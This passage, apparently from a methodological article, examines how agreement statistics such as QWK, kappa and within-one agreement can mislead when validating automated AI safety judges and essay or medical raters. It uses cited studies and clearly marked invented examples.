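| Collection | QWK of two humans | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | Stronger model |
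|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

The comparison is approximate because the models' results come from slightly different setups. Still, the ELLIPSE model would fail a fixed threshold of 0.70 even though it is well above the level of a single human rater. Defenders of the one-point tolerance can fairly cite this as a case where much of the apparent error is in the human labels.

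But Uto assumes that the raters' errors are independent and average zero, which is the point in dispute here. If both raters give long essays a point too much, averaging their scores won't remove the error, and the calculation will count it as a real difference between essays because both raters make it on the same ones. Uto acknowledges that the true ceiling may be lower when raters share a bias. The ceilings therefore show how much disagreement random error could explain, but not whether random error is the cause.

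Comparing the judge's differences from people with people's differences from each other helps distinguish noise from error. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for a judge that scores how biased a chatbot's answers are, and found that the signed differences between a person and the judge had a similar distribution to those between two people. A constant shift in the judge's scores would have moved the whole distribution to one side, so this result is better evidence of harmless noise than a high rate of within-one-point agreement.

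### Six high-risk skills

In another study, within-one agreement was also above 90%, but the same comparison points to error. *SkillSelect-Serve* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends "skills" to small AI agents within limits on length, available tools and risk. A skill is a package of instructions, code templates and similar material that an agent can load for a task. A low-cost language model labelled the risk of all 35,353 skills in the registry as none, low, medium or high.

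To check those labels, two graduate students independently labelled 120 of the skills without seeing any model's answers. Zheng and colleagues rounded the average of the two human labels to get a consensus, and compared it with the low-cost model and with a frontier model:

| Who is compared | Exact agreement | Within one level | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 95.0% | 100% | 0.95 |
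| Human consensus and low-cost model | 70.8% | 93.3% | 0.63 |
| Human consensus and frontier model | 66.7% | 91.7% | 0.59 |

Zheng and colleagues describe agreement between humans and models as near its ceiling, at 93% to 99%, when a one-level difference counts as agreement. That range combines the risk labels with a separate check of how relevant skills were to a task, and it omits the frontier model's 91.7%. They also write that all disagreements about risk stayed within one level, but their table shows 93.3% of 120 skills, or 112, within one level, so the other 8 were at least two levels apart.

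The human raters called six of the 120 skills high-risk, and the low-cost model rated all six medium. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the skills were next to the boundary that matters and that the model had not mistaken them for benign ones. This fairly describes the size of the errors, since a medium label still indicates some risk and a label of "none" would have been much worse.

On a critical reading, the model found none of the six skills people considered most dangerous. Six cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 0% to 39%. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the misses. The model differed from the human consensus on 29% of all 120 skills, and at that rate it would miss all six high-risk skills only about once in 1,600 samples. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain them either, because the two students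 agreed on 95% of the skills.

A one-level error can also change what the system recommends. The system converts the four levels to risk scores of 0, 0.25, 0.55 and 1.0, so the largest step is from medium to high. It can refuse any skill that would take the total score above a set budget. Under the strictest budget that Zheng and colleagues tested, 0.75, it would always refuse a skill labelled high-risk but could accept the same skill if it were labelled medium.

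If the six high-risk labels are those of the human consensus, a model that labelled every skill "low" would be within one level on the other 114, or 95%, which is better than either real model.

The relevance check shows the direction of disagreement more clearly. The students and another language model rated 300 pairs of tasks and skills on a three-level scale, and 99.3% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human consensus. Of the 108 pairs on which they differed, the humans gave the higher rating on 100. Zheng and colleagues call this disagreement systematic and argue that it makes their results conservative, because the model rates fewer recommendations as useful than people would. That is reasonable for relevance, but risk labels that are too low make the recommendations look safer than people would consider them.

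### When high and low errors cancel

Judges can also be wrong in opposite directions at the two ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested how well models score a screening test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings included about 100 at each score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, and an image model trained on such drawings was within one point on 91%.

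The average error was 0.67 points for GPT-5 and 0.52 for the trained model. Together with the other published figures, these averages imply that GPT-5 matched the human score exactly on a little over 40% of the drawings and the trained model on a little under 60%. GPT-5 tended to give a 1 to drawings with a human score of 0 and a 4 to drawings with a human score of 5. These errors offset each other, so the average signed difference could be close to zero.

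Some of this is unavoidable, because a score of 0 can only go up and a 5 can only go down. The label distribution helps separate this effect from a real tendency toward middle scores. With equal numbers of drawings at each level, random slips would move as many 1s down to 0 as 0s up to 1, and the distribution would stay flat. The language models instead gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, didn't remove the tendency.

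Signed differences can also vary between the systems under test. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge gave work that people had produced with GPT models an average of 3.85, compared with 3.52 from human raters. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge therefore overrated the GPT work by 0.33 points and the Claude work by 0.16, although the difference between these shifts could still be chance (p = 0.07). An evaluator who compares systems should still check the shift for each one, because unequal shifts can change their ranking.

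### One-point differences add up

Two judges can each be within one point of a human label and still be two points from each other, as when the human labels an output 3 and the judges answer 2 and 4. Suppose the company replaces Judge B with a judge that adds a point to every human label except 5. Both judges have 100% within-one agreement with the humans, but they have 72% within-one agreement with each other and never give the same label. The number of outputs labelled 4 or 5 would rise from 4 to 30 on the same 200 outputs, and the company might conclude that its chatbot had become much more dangerous.

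Checking every version against the same human labels at least limits the damage, since two versions that are always within a point of the humans can't be more than two points apart. Checking each new version only against the previous one sets no such limit. The next table starts with Judge B and assumes that each later version lowers its predecessor's labels by a point wherever it can:

| Labels from | Average label | Outputs labelled 4 or 5 | Exact agreement with predecessor | Within one of predecessor | Within one of humans |
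|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.54 | 14 | – | – | – |
| Version 1 (Judge B) | 1.24 | 4 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Version 2 | 1.09 | 0 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Version 3 | 1.02 | 0 | 93% | 100% | 85% |
| Version 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 98% | 100% | 85% |

Each version is compared with its predecessor, and version 1 is compared with the human labels. Version 4 labels every output harmless, although every version passed the within-one check perfectly. Exact agreement with the predecessor improves from version to version because more labels are already at the lowest point on the scale and can't fall further.

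Real upgrades are rarely this regular, but they do change scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in severity in each. The largest was 133 points out of 1,000, about two-thirds of a level on each competency, so two such shifts in the same direction would exceed one level. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Random selection would have changed about 70%. The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores could hardly determine a top 30%.

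Ordinary measures such as QWK can help evaluators detect such changes. QWK changed in four of the five upgrades, although Sunkavalli had predicted before collecting data that it would stay almost the same while severity shifted. Evaluators can check more directly by having the old and new versions score the same fixed set of items and examining the signed differences. With 20 essays, this check caught four of the five shifts; detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

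The company could do the same with outputs that humans have already labelled, if it chooses them from the whole scale. In a random sample of 20, Judge B would lower only about six labels, because most of the outputs would already be labelled 1. In a sample with four outputs at each level, it would lower 16.

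## Whether the choice of measure changes which automated judge is trusted

The company with 200 labelled outputs still has to choose between Judge A, Judge B and Judge C. The next table repeats their scores from the earlier sections and adds Pearson and rank correlations. Rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to each output's position when the outputs are sorted by score, with tied outputs sharing a position.

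| Measure | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 15% | 70% | 94% | C |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.88 | C |
| Linear kappa | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.85 | C |
| QWK | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 | C |
| Ordinal alpha | −0.29 | 0.66 | 0.84 | C |
| Linear AC2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | C |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.77 | 0.84 | C |
| Recall at a cut of 4 | 0% | 29% | 86% | C |
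| Within-one agreement | 93% | 100% | 94% | B |
| Within-one, averaged over human labels | 60% | 100% | 95% | B |
| T index | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 | B |
| Within-one kappa | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | B |
| Quadratic AC2 | 0.852 | 0.971 | 0.966 | B |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 0.92 | 0.85 | B |

Four of the six measures that favour Judge B do not penalise one-point misses, the only kind Judge B makes. Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant shift, so Judge B's low scoring barely reduces it. Quadratic AC2 slightly favours Judge B because Judge B's labels are more clustered than Judge C's, which lowers AC2's estimate of chance agreement.

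The two correlations disagree because Judge B gives a 1 to outputs that humans labelled either 1 or 2. That error is small in points, but the step from 1 to 2 is the largest on the scale when measured in ranks, because 140 outputs share the lowest rank.

The choice of measure also affects which judges pass. All three would pass a requirement of 90% within-one agreement. Judges B and C also pass the usual thresholds for exact agreement and QWK, but only Judge C passes those for alpha and average scores as well.

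### Essay-scoring systems in 2012

A dispute of this kind began in 2012, when Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine automated essay-scoring systems with human readers on eight sets of essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize. They reported exact agreement, exact-plus-adjacent agreement, kappa, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and correlation. They concluded that the systems could produce scores similar to human ones, and a university press release described the accuracy as virtually identical.

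Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, reexamined their tables and rejected that conclusion. The next table gives his figures for two readers compared with each other and for the median of the nine systems. Readers scored set 2 twice, once for content and style and once for conventions such as grammar.

| Essay set | Exact: two readers | Exact: median system | QWK: two readers | QWK: median system |
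|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.64** | 0.44 | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| 2, content and style | **0.76** | 0.68 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| 2, conventions | **0.73** | 0.66 | **0.76** | 0.66 |
| 3 | **0.72** | 0.69 | **0.77** | 0.72 |
| 4 | **0.76** | 0.65 | **0.85** | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | **0.68** | 0.74 | **0.81** |
| 6 | 0.63 | **0.64** | 0.74 | **0.76** |
| 7 | **0.28** | 0.12 | 0.72 | **0.77** |
| 8 | **0.29** | 0.16 | 0.61 | **0.68** |

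The readers lead on seven of the nine rows by exact agreement, but the median system leads on five by QWK. The lead switches from the readers to the median system on sets 1, 7 and 8. Unweighted kappa gives the same winner as exact agreement on every row, and Pearson correlation gives the same winner as QWK.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because the readers and the systems had different targets. Shermis and Hamner compared the readers with each other but compared the systems with a final score based on both readers. In set 1, each reader gave a score from 1 to 6, and the final score was the sum of their two scores, from 2 to 12. The systems therefore had to match a score with eleven possible values, while the readers had to match one with six, which lowers the systems' exact agreement.

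The sum favours the systems under QWK, however, because two readings contain less random error than one. Uto's human-like ceiling, described in the previous section, gives the QWK that a single reader's level of error would produce against a combined score. Starting from the readers' QWK with each other, it comes to 0.78 for set 1, 0.78 for set 7 and 0.68 for set 8. The median systems scored 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68. Their apparent lead over the readers on these sets is about what the steadier target would produce by itself. (The calculation assumes that the readers' errors are independent and equally large, and in set 8 a third reader settled some of the scores.)

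Perelman objects in particular to the comparison for sets 3 to 6, where the final score was the higher of the two readers' scores. In set 5, the readers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, while the final scores averaged 2.51 and the systems' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54. A system trained on such scores can learn to round up borderline essays. Perelman compares this to two job applicants who must match earlier scores, only one of whom has been told that the higher score will count.

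Set 2 is a fairer test, because the first reader's score was the target for both the second reader and the systems. The second reader beat all nine systems on exact agreement, unweighted kappa and QWK, for both kinds of score. On content and style, for example, the second reader's exact agreement was 0.76 and the best system's was 0.70. The corresponding QWK values were 0.80 and 0.74. This is only one set of essays, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between the measures came from the mismatched targets.

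Perelman left out a table of exact-plus-adjacent agreement because many values were 0.99 for readers and systems alike, much as in the counselling study.

The choice of measure also affected how officials could read the evidence. *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018), the Joint Education Oversight Committee's report for Ohio's legislature, reviewed a later version of the results. It describes the systems' average scores as comparable to human ones but their kappas as inferior. The systems' kappas were lower on most of the sets, but on set 5 the median system's kappa was 0.55 and the human readers' was 0.44. Shermis recommended the best systems as second readers for high-stakes tests, subject to further validity studies.

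### Three models and a panel of spine surgeons

The measures conflict more sharply in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026). The study used the results of a vote by 77 surgeons on which details papers about this kind of surgery should always report, such as complications or the instruments used. Three AI models rated 166 of these details from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether papers should report them.

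The researchers then grouped the models' answers (1–2, 3 and 4–5) and compared them with the panel's three classes (no consensus, moderate agreement and strong agreement). The rank correlations in the table use the original five levels and the percentage of surgeons in favour.

| Model | Exact agreement | AC2 | Linear kappa | Rank correlation | Answers of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.506 | 0.356 | 0.191 | 0.622 | 81.3% |
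| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.512 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 0.709 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.518 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.565 | 95.8% |

The models have almost the same exact agreement and AC2, but Claude's kappa is two and a half times GPT-5.2's. İyigün and colleagues attribute the difference in kappa to its sensitivity to skewed answers. They conclude that kappa can't be interpreted here and that the data don't support ranking the models by categorical agreement.

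Given the baseline from the section on skill, the equal scores on these measures mainly show that all three models did little better than approving everything. The panel strongly agreed on 82 of the 166 details, so a model that answered 5 every time would match it on those 82 (49.4%). The three models matched it on 84, 85 and 86. With linear weights, the constant answer would have an AC2 of 0.32, close to the models' 0.34 to 0.36.

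GPT-5.2 gave 159 of the 166 details a 4 or 5. Its kappa is close to 0 because its answers, once grouped, hardly distinguish one detail from another. The low kappa therefore reflects the model's answers as well as how the statistic works.

However, the kappas depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the answers:

| Grouping of the five levels | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
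| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.312 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.292 | 0.373 | 0.290 |

Only Claude and Gemini swap places, although İyigün and colleagues say that the order of the models reverses. GPT-5.2 stays last, though by just 0.002 in the bottom row. The original grouping combined 4s and 5s, the answers the models gave most often. Keeping them separate raises every kappa and puts Gemini first, as the rank correlation does. Much of the problem therefore came from merging two levels that the models still distinguished.

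The study also reports PABAK values between 0.01 and 0.04, which suggest almost no agreement beyond chance. Those values match the two-category formula. With three categories, the same exact agreement gives a PABAK of 0.26 to 0.28.

Counting the disagreements by direction is more informative than any of these coefficients. All three models endorsed 31 details that fewer than half the surgeons had supported. Of the details that at least 85% of the surgeons supported, all but one were endorsed by all three models. Someone who wants a model to pick out the essential details has reason to distrust all three, whichever has the highest kappa.

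Exact and within-one agreement also ranked the models differently in a small test in the same study. The researchers submitted 40 of the details to each model three times. Claude gave the same answer in all three runs on 67.5% of them, compared with 55.0% for Gemini. But Gemini's three answers stayed within a point of each other on 90.0%, compared with 85.0% for Claude, and Gemini's alpha was higher too (0.93 against 0.87). The gap was five details for exact agreement and two for within-one agreement, so another sample could easily remove either.

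### What three published figures leave open

Studies that validate safety judges often report only a few measures. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models write harmful content in their visible reasoning even when the final answer is safe. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, including privacy and child safety. To check the judges, three people scored 80 texts on the same principles, which gave 1,600 scores per person.

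| Text and measure | Two humans | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: exact agreement | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Reasoning: Pearson correlation | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Reasoning: kappa at a cut of 4 | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Final answer: exact agreement | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Final answer: Pearson correlation | 0.780 | 0.820 |
| Final answer: kappa at a cut of 4 | 0.683 | 0.741 |

On every measure, a judge agreed with a person slightly more, on average, than two people agreed with each other. Both comparisons use the same texts, so we can draw this conclusion without knowing how the scores were distributed. Li and colleagues also tested the cut that their main analysis uses, which many validation studies don't do.

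How good 84.7% is remains unclear, because the answer depends on how many of the scores were 1. The two samples below are invented. Each has 1,000 pairs of scores and reproduces the published figures for reasoning, rounded to two decimal places:

| | Mostly harmless scores | Widely spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human shares of labels 1 to 5 | 82, 11, 4, 3, 0% | 50, 10, 10, 15, 15% |
| Exact agreement | 84.7% | 84.7% |
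| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa at a cut of 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Within-one agreement | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| Exact agreement if the judge always answered 1 | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| Within-one agreement if the judge always answered 2 | 97.0% | 70.0% |

The judge's exact agreement is less than three percentage points above that of the best constant answer on the mostly harmless sample, and almost 35 points above it on the widely spread sample. Yet within-one agreement is much higher on the mostly harmless sample, where the judge has little room to improve on a constant answer.

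The two samples can share a correlation because correlation depends on errors relative to the spread of the labels. If the judge and the human have about the same average label and the same variance $s^2$, and their correlation is $r$, the average squared distance between their labels is

$$\overline{d^2} = 2s^2(1-r)$$

The variance is about 0.47 on the harmless sample and 2.43 on the other. A correlation of 0.80 therefore allows an average squared distance of 0.19 on the harmless sample and 0.98 on the other. If both samples have the same share of mismatches, the mismatches must be much larger on the sample with the wider spread.

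The real scores are probably closer to the mostly harmless sample. In the full study, no model's average severity exceeded 1.09, so at least 91% of the judges' scores must have been 1. Li and colleagues chose the 80 texts to balance different kinds of failure, which must have raised the share of severe scores. But a text counted as harmful if it scored 4 or more on just one of twenty principles, and a text about poisoning somebody may well score 1 on election interference and piracy. If half the texts were harmful, as few as 2.5% of all scores could be 4 or 5.

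Classifying a text as harmful based on its highest score also makes errors on single principles matter more. On the mostly harmless sample, the judge gives a 4 to nine (less than 1%) of the 970 items that the human scored below 4. But each harmless text gets twenty scores, so if the errors were independent, about 17% of harmless texts would receive at least one false 4.

The false-alarm rate in the full study must be much lower than that. A false 4 on the reasoning before a safe answer would count as a "leak", and for 13 of the 15 models leaks made up less than 1% of prompts. Li and colleagues average the two judges' scores before applying the cut, so one judge's false 4 is often not enough to cross it, and most ordinary texts are probably far from the boundary. Still, a kappa for single scores doesn't test the decision about a whole text, which could be tested without new labels by calculating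 kappa on each text's highest averaged score.

### How balancing the sample changes the measures

Balancing affects some measures far more than others. Suppose the company's sample had 40 outputs at each level, as in the section on decisions, and Judges B and C made the same kinds of error at the same rates:

| Measure | B: original | B: balanced | C: original | C: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
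| Exact agreement | 70% | 20% | 94% | 95% |
| Within-one agreement | 100% | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Linear kappa | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| QWK | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a cut of 4 | 29% | 50% | 86% | 90% |

Judge B's exact agreement falls sharply because all its matches are on harmless outputs, which now make up only a fifth of the sample. The gap between the two judges widens from 24 percentage points to 75. Judge B's within-one agreement doesn't change and its Pearson correlation rises, so an evaluator who reported only those two measures would gain nothing from balancing the sample.

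Judge B's recall rises because 5s are now as common as 4s. Judge B lowers a 5 to a 4, which is still above the cut, but lowers a 4 to a 3, which is below it. Balanced samples can therefore overstate recall on a company's ordinary traffic, where 4s usually outnumber 5s.

The 80 texts in *Chain of Risk* were balanced by type of failure, not by score, so these figures don't carry over directly. Including more harmful texts usually raises kappa by lowering chance agreement. The effect on exact agreement depends on whether harmful texts are harder for the judge to score than harmless ones. For ordinary prompts, where nearly every score is 1, the published exact agreement of 84.7% could therefore be too low and the kappa of 0.71 too high.

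### When several measures repeat the same evidence

Reporting more measures doesn't always add information. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) audited 24 recent papers that used or evaluated automated judges. The papers typically reported several correlations together for graded scores, and accuracy, kappa or F1 (which combines precision and recall) for two-way labels. Few explained how they handled ties or cases where the judge gave no valid answer.

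With two-way labels, Pearson correlation, rank correlation and three other common statistics have the same value, which is 0.52 for Judge B at a cut of 4. A paper that reported all five would have no more evidence than if it reported one, though it would seem to. Kappa adds information because it falls below the correlation when the judge and the humans flag different shares of the outputs. Judge B flags 2% and the humans flag 7%, so its kappa is only 0.43.

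On a five-point scale the correlations can differ, as they do for Judge B (0.92 and 0.77). Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa, or another coefficient that accounts for order, for ratings from 1 to 5. Following this advice doesn't guarantee a good judge, since Judge B has a QWK of 0.79.

They also show that accuracy, kappa, F1 and correlation can't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. If ten of 100 outputs are harmful and a judge flags five of those and nothing else, its accuracy is 95% and its kappa is 0.64. If only five are harmful and the judge flags all five plus five harmless ones, accuracy and kappa are the same, but recall rises from 50% to 100%. A company that wants to catch harmful outputs would much prefer the second result.

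How evaluators treat missing answers can matter just as much. They may drop the outputs a judge declines to label, count them as negative, or keep "cannot assess" as a separate category. Rao and Callison-Burch stress that evaluators answer a different question with each option. If a safety judge refuses to label the most graphic outputs, dropping them hides the cases the company most needs to catch.

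Their advice to resample whole texts when calculating confidence intervals also applies to *Chain of Risk*. Scores on the same text tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,600 scores on 80 texts carry less information than 1,600 scores on separate texts. Treating every score as independent would make the judges' small lead over the humans look more certain than it is.

### The same measure on different scales

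Two judges may be hard to compare even when evaluators use the same measure. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* had panels of twelve people and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. It measured agreement with an intraclass correlation that penalises differences in level as well as order.

A model's scores on one scale converted fairly well into its scores on another for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They converted much less well for open-ended tasks such as rating summaries, which suggests that changing the scale changed more than the numbers. The scale on which models agreed best with people also differed by benchmark. A judge validated on a scale of 0–5 may therefore look better than one validated on 0–10 simply because of the scale.

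The study's two kinds of intraclass correlation can also leave very different impressions. One describes a single rater and the other describes the average of a panel. The formula that Uto uses for the average of two raters extends to $k$ raters, with $\rho_1$ again the value for one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

A modest single-rater reliability of 0.50 rises to 0.92 when the ratings of twelve raters are averaged. In the study, the human panel and the model panel were both highly reliable on every scale, but they agreed with each other less than one might expect from those figures. The panel value is appropriate if the company plans to average the labels of several judges. If it plans to use one judge, it needs the single-rater value and that judge's agreement with people.
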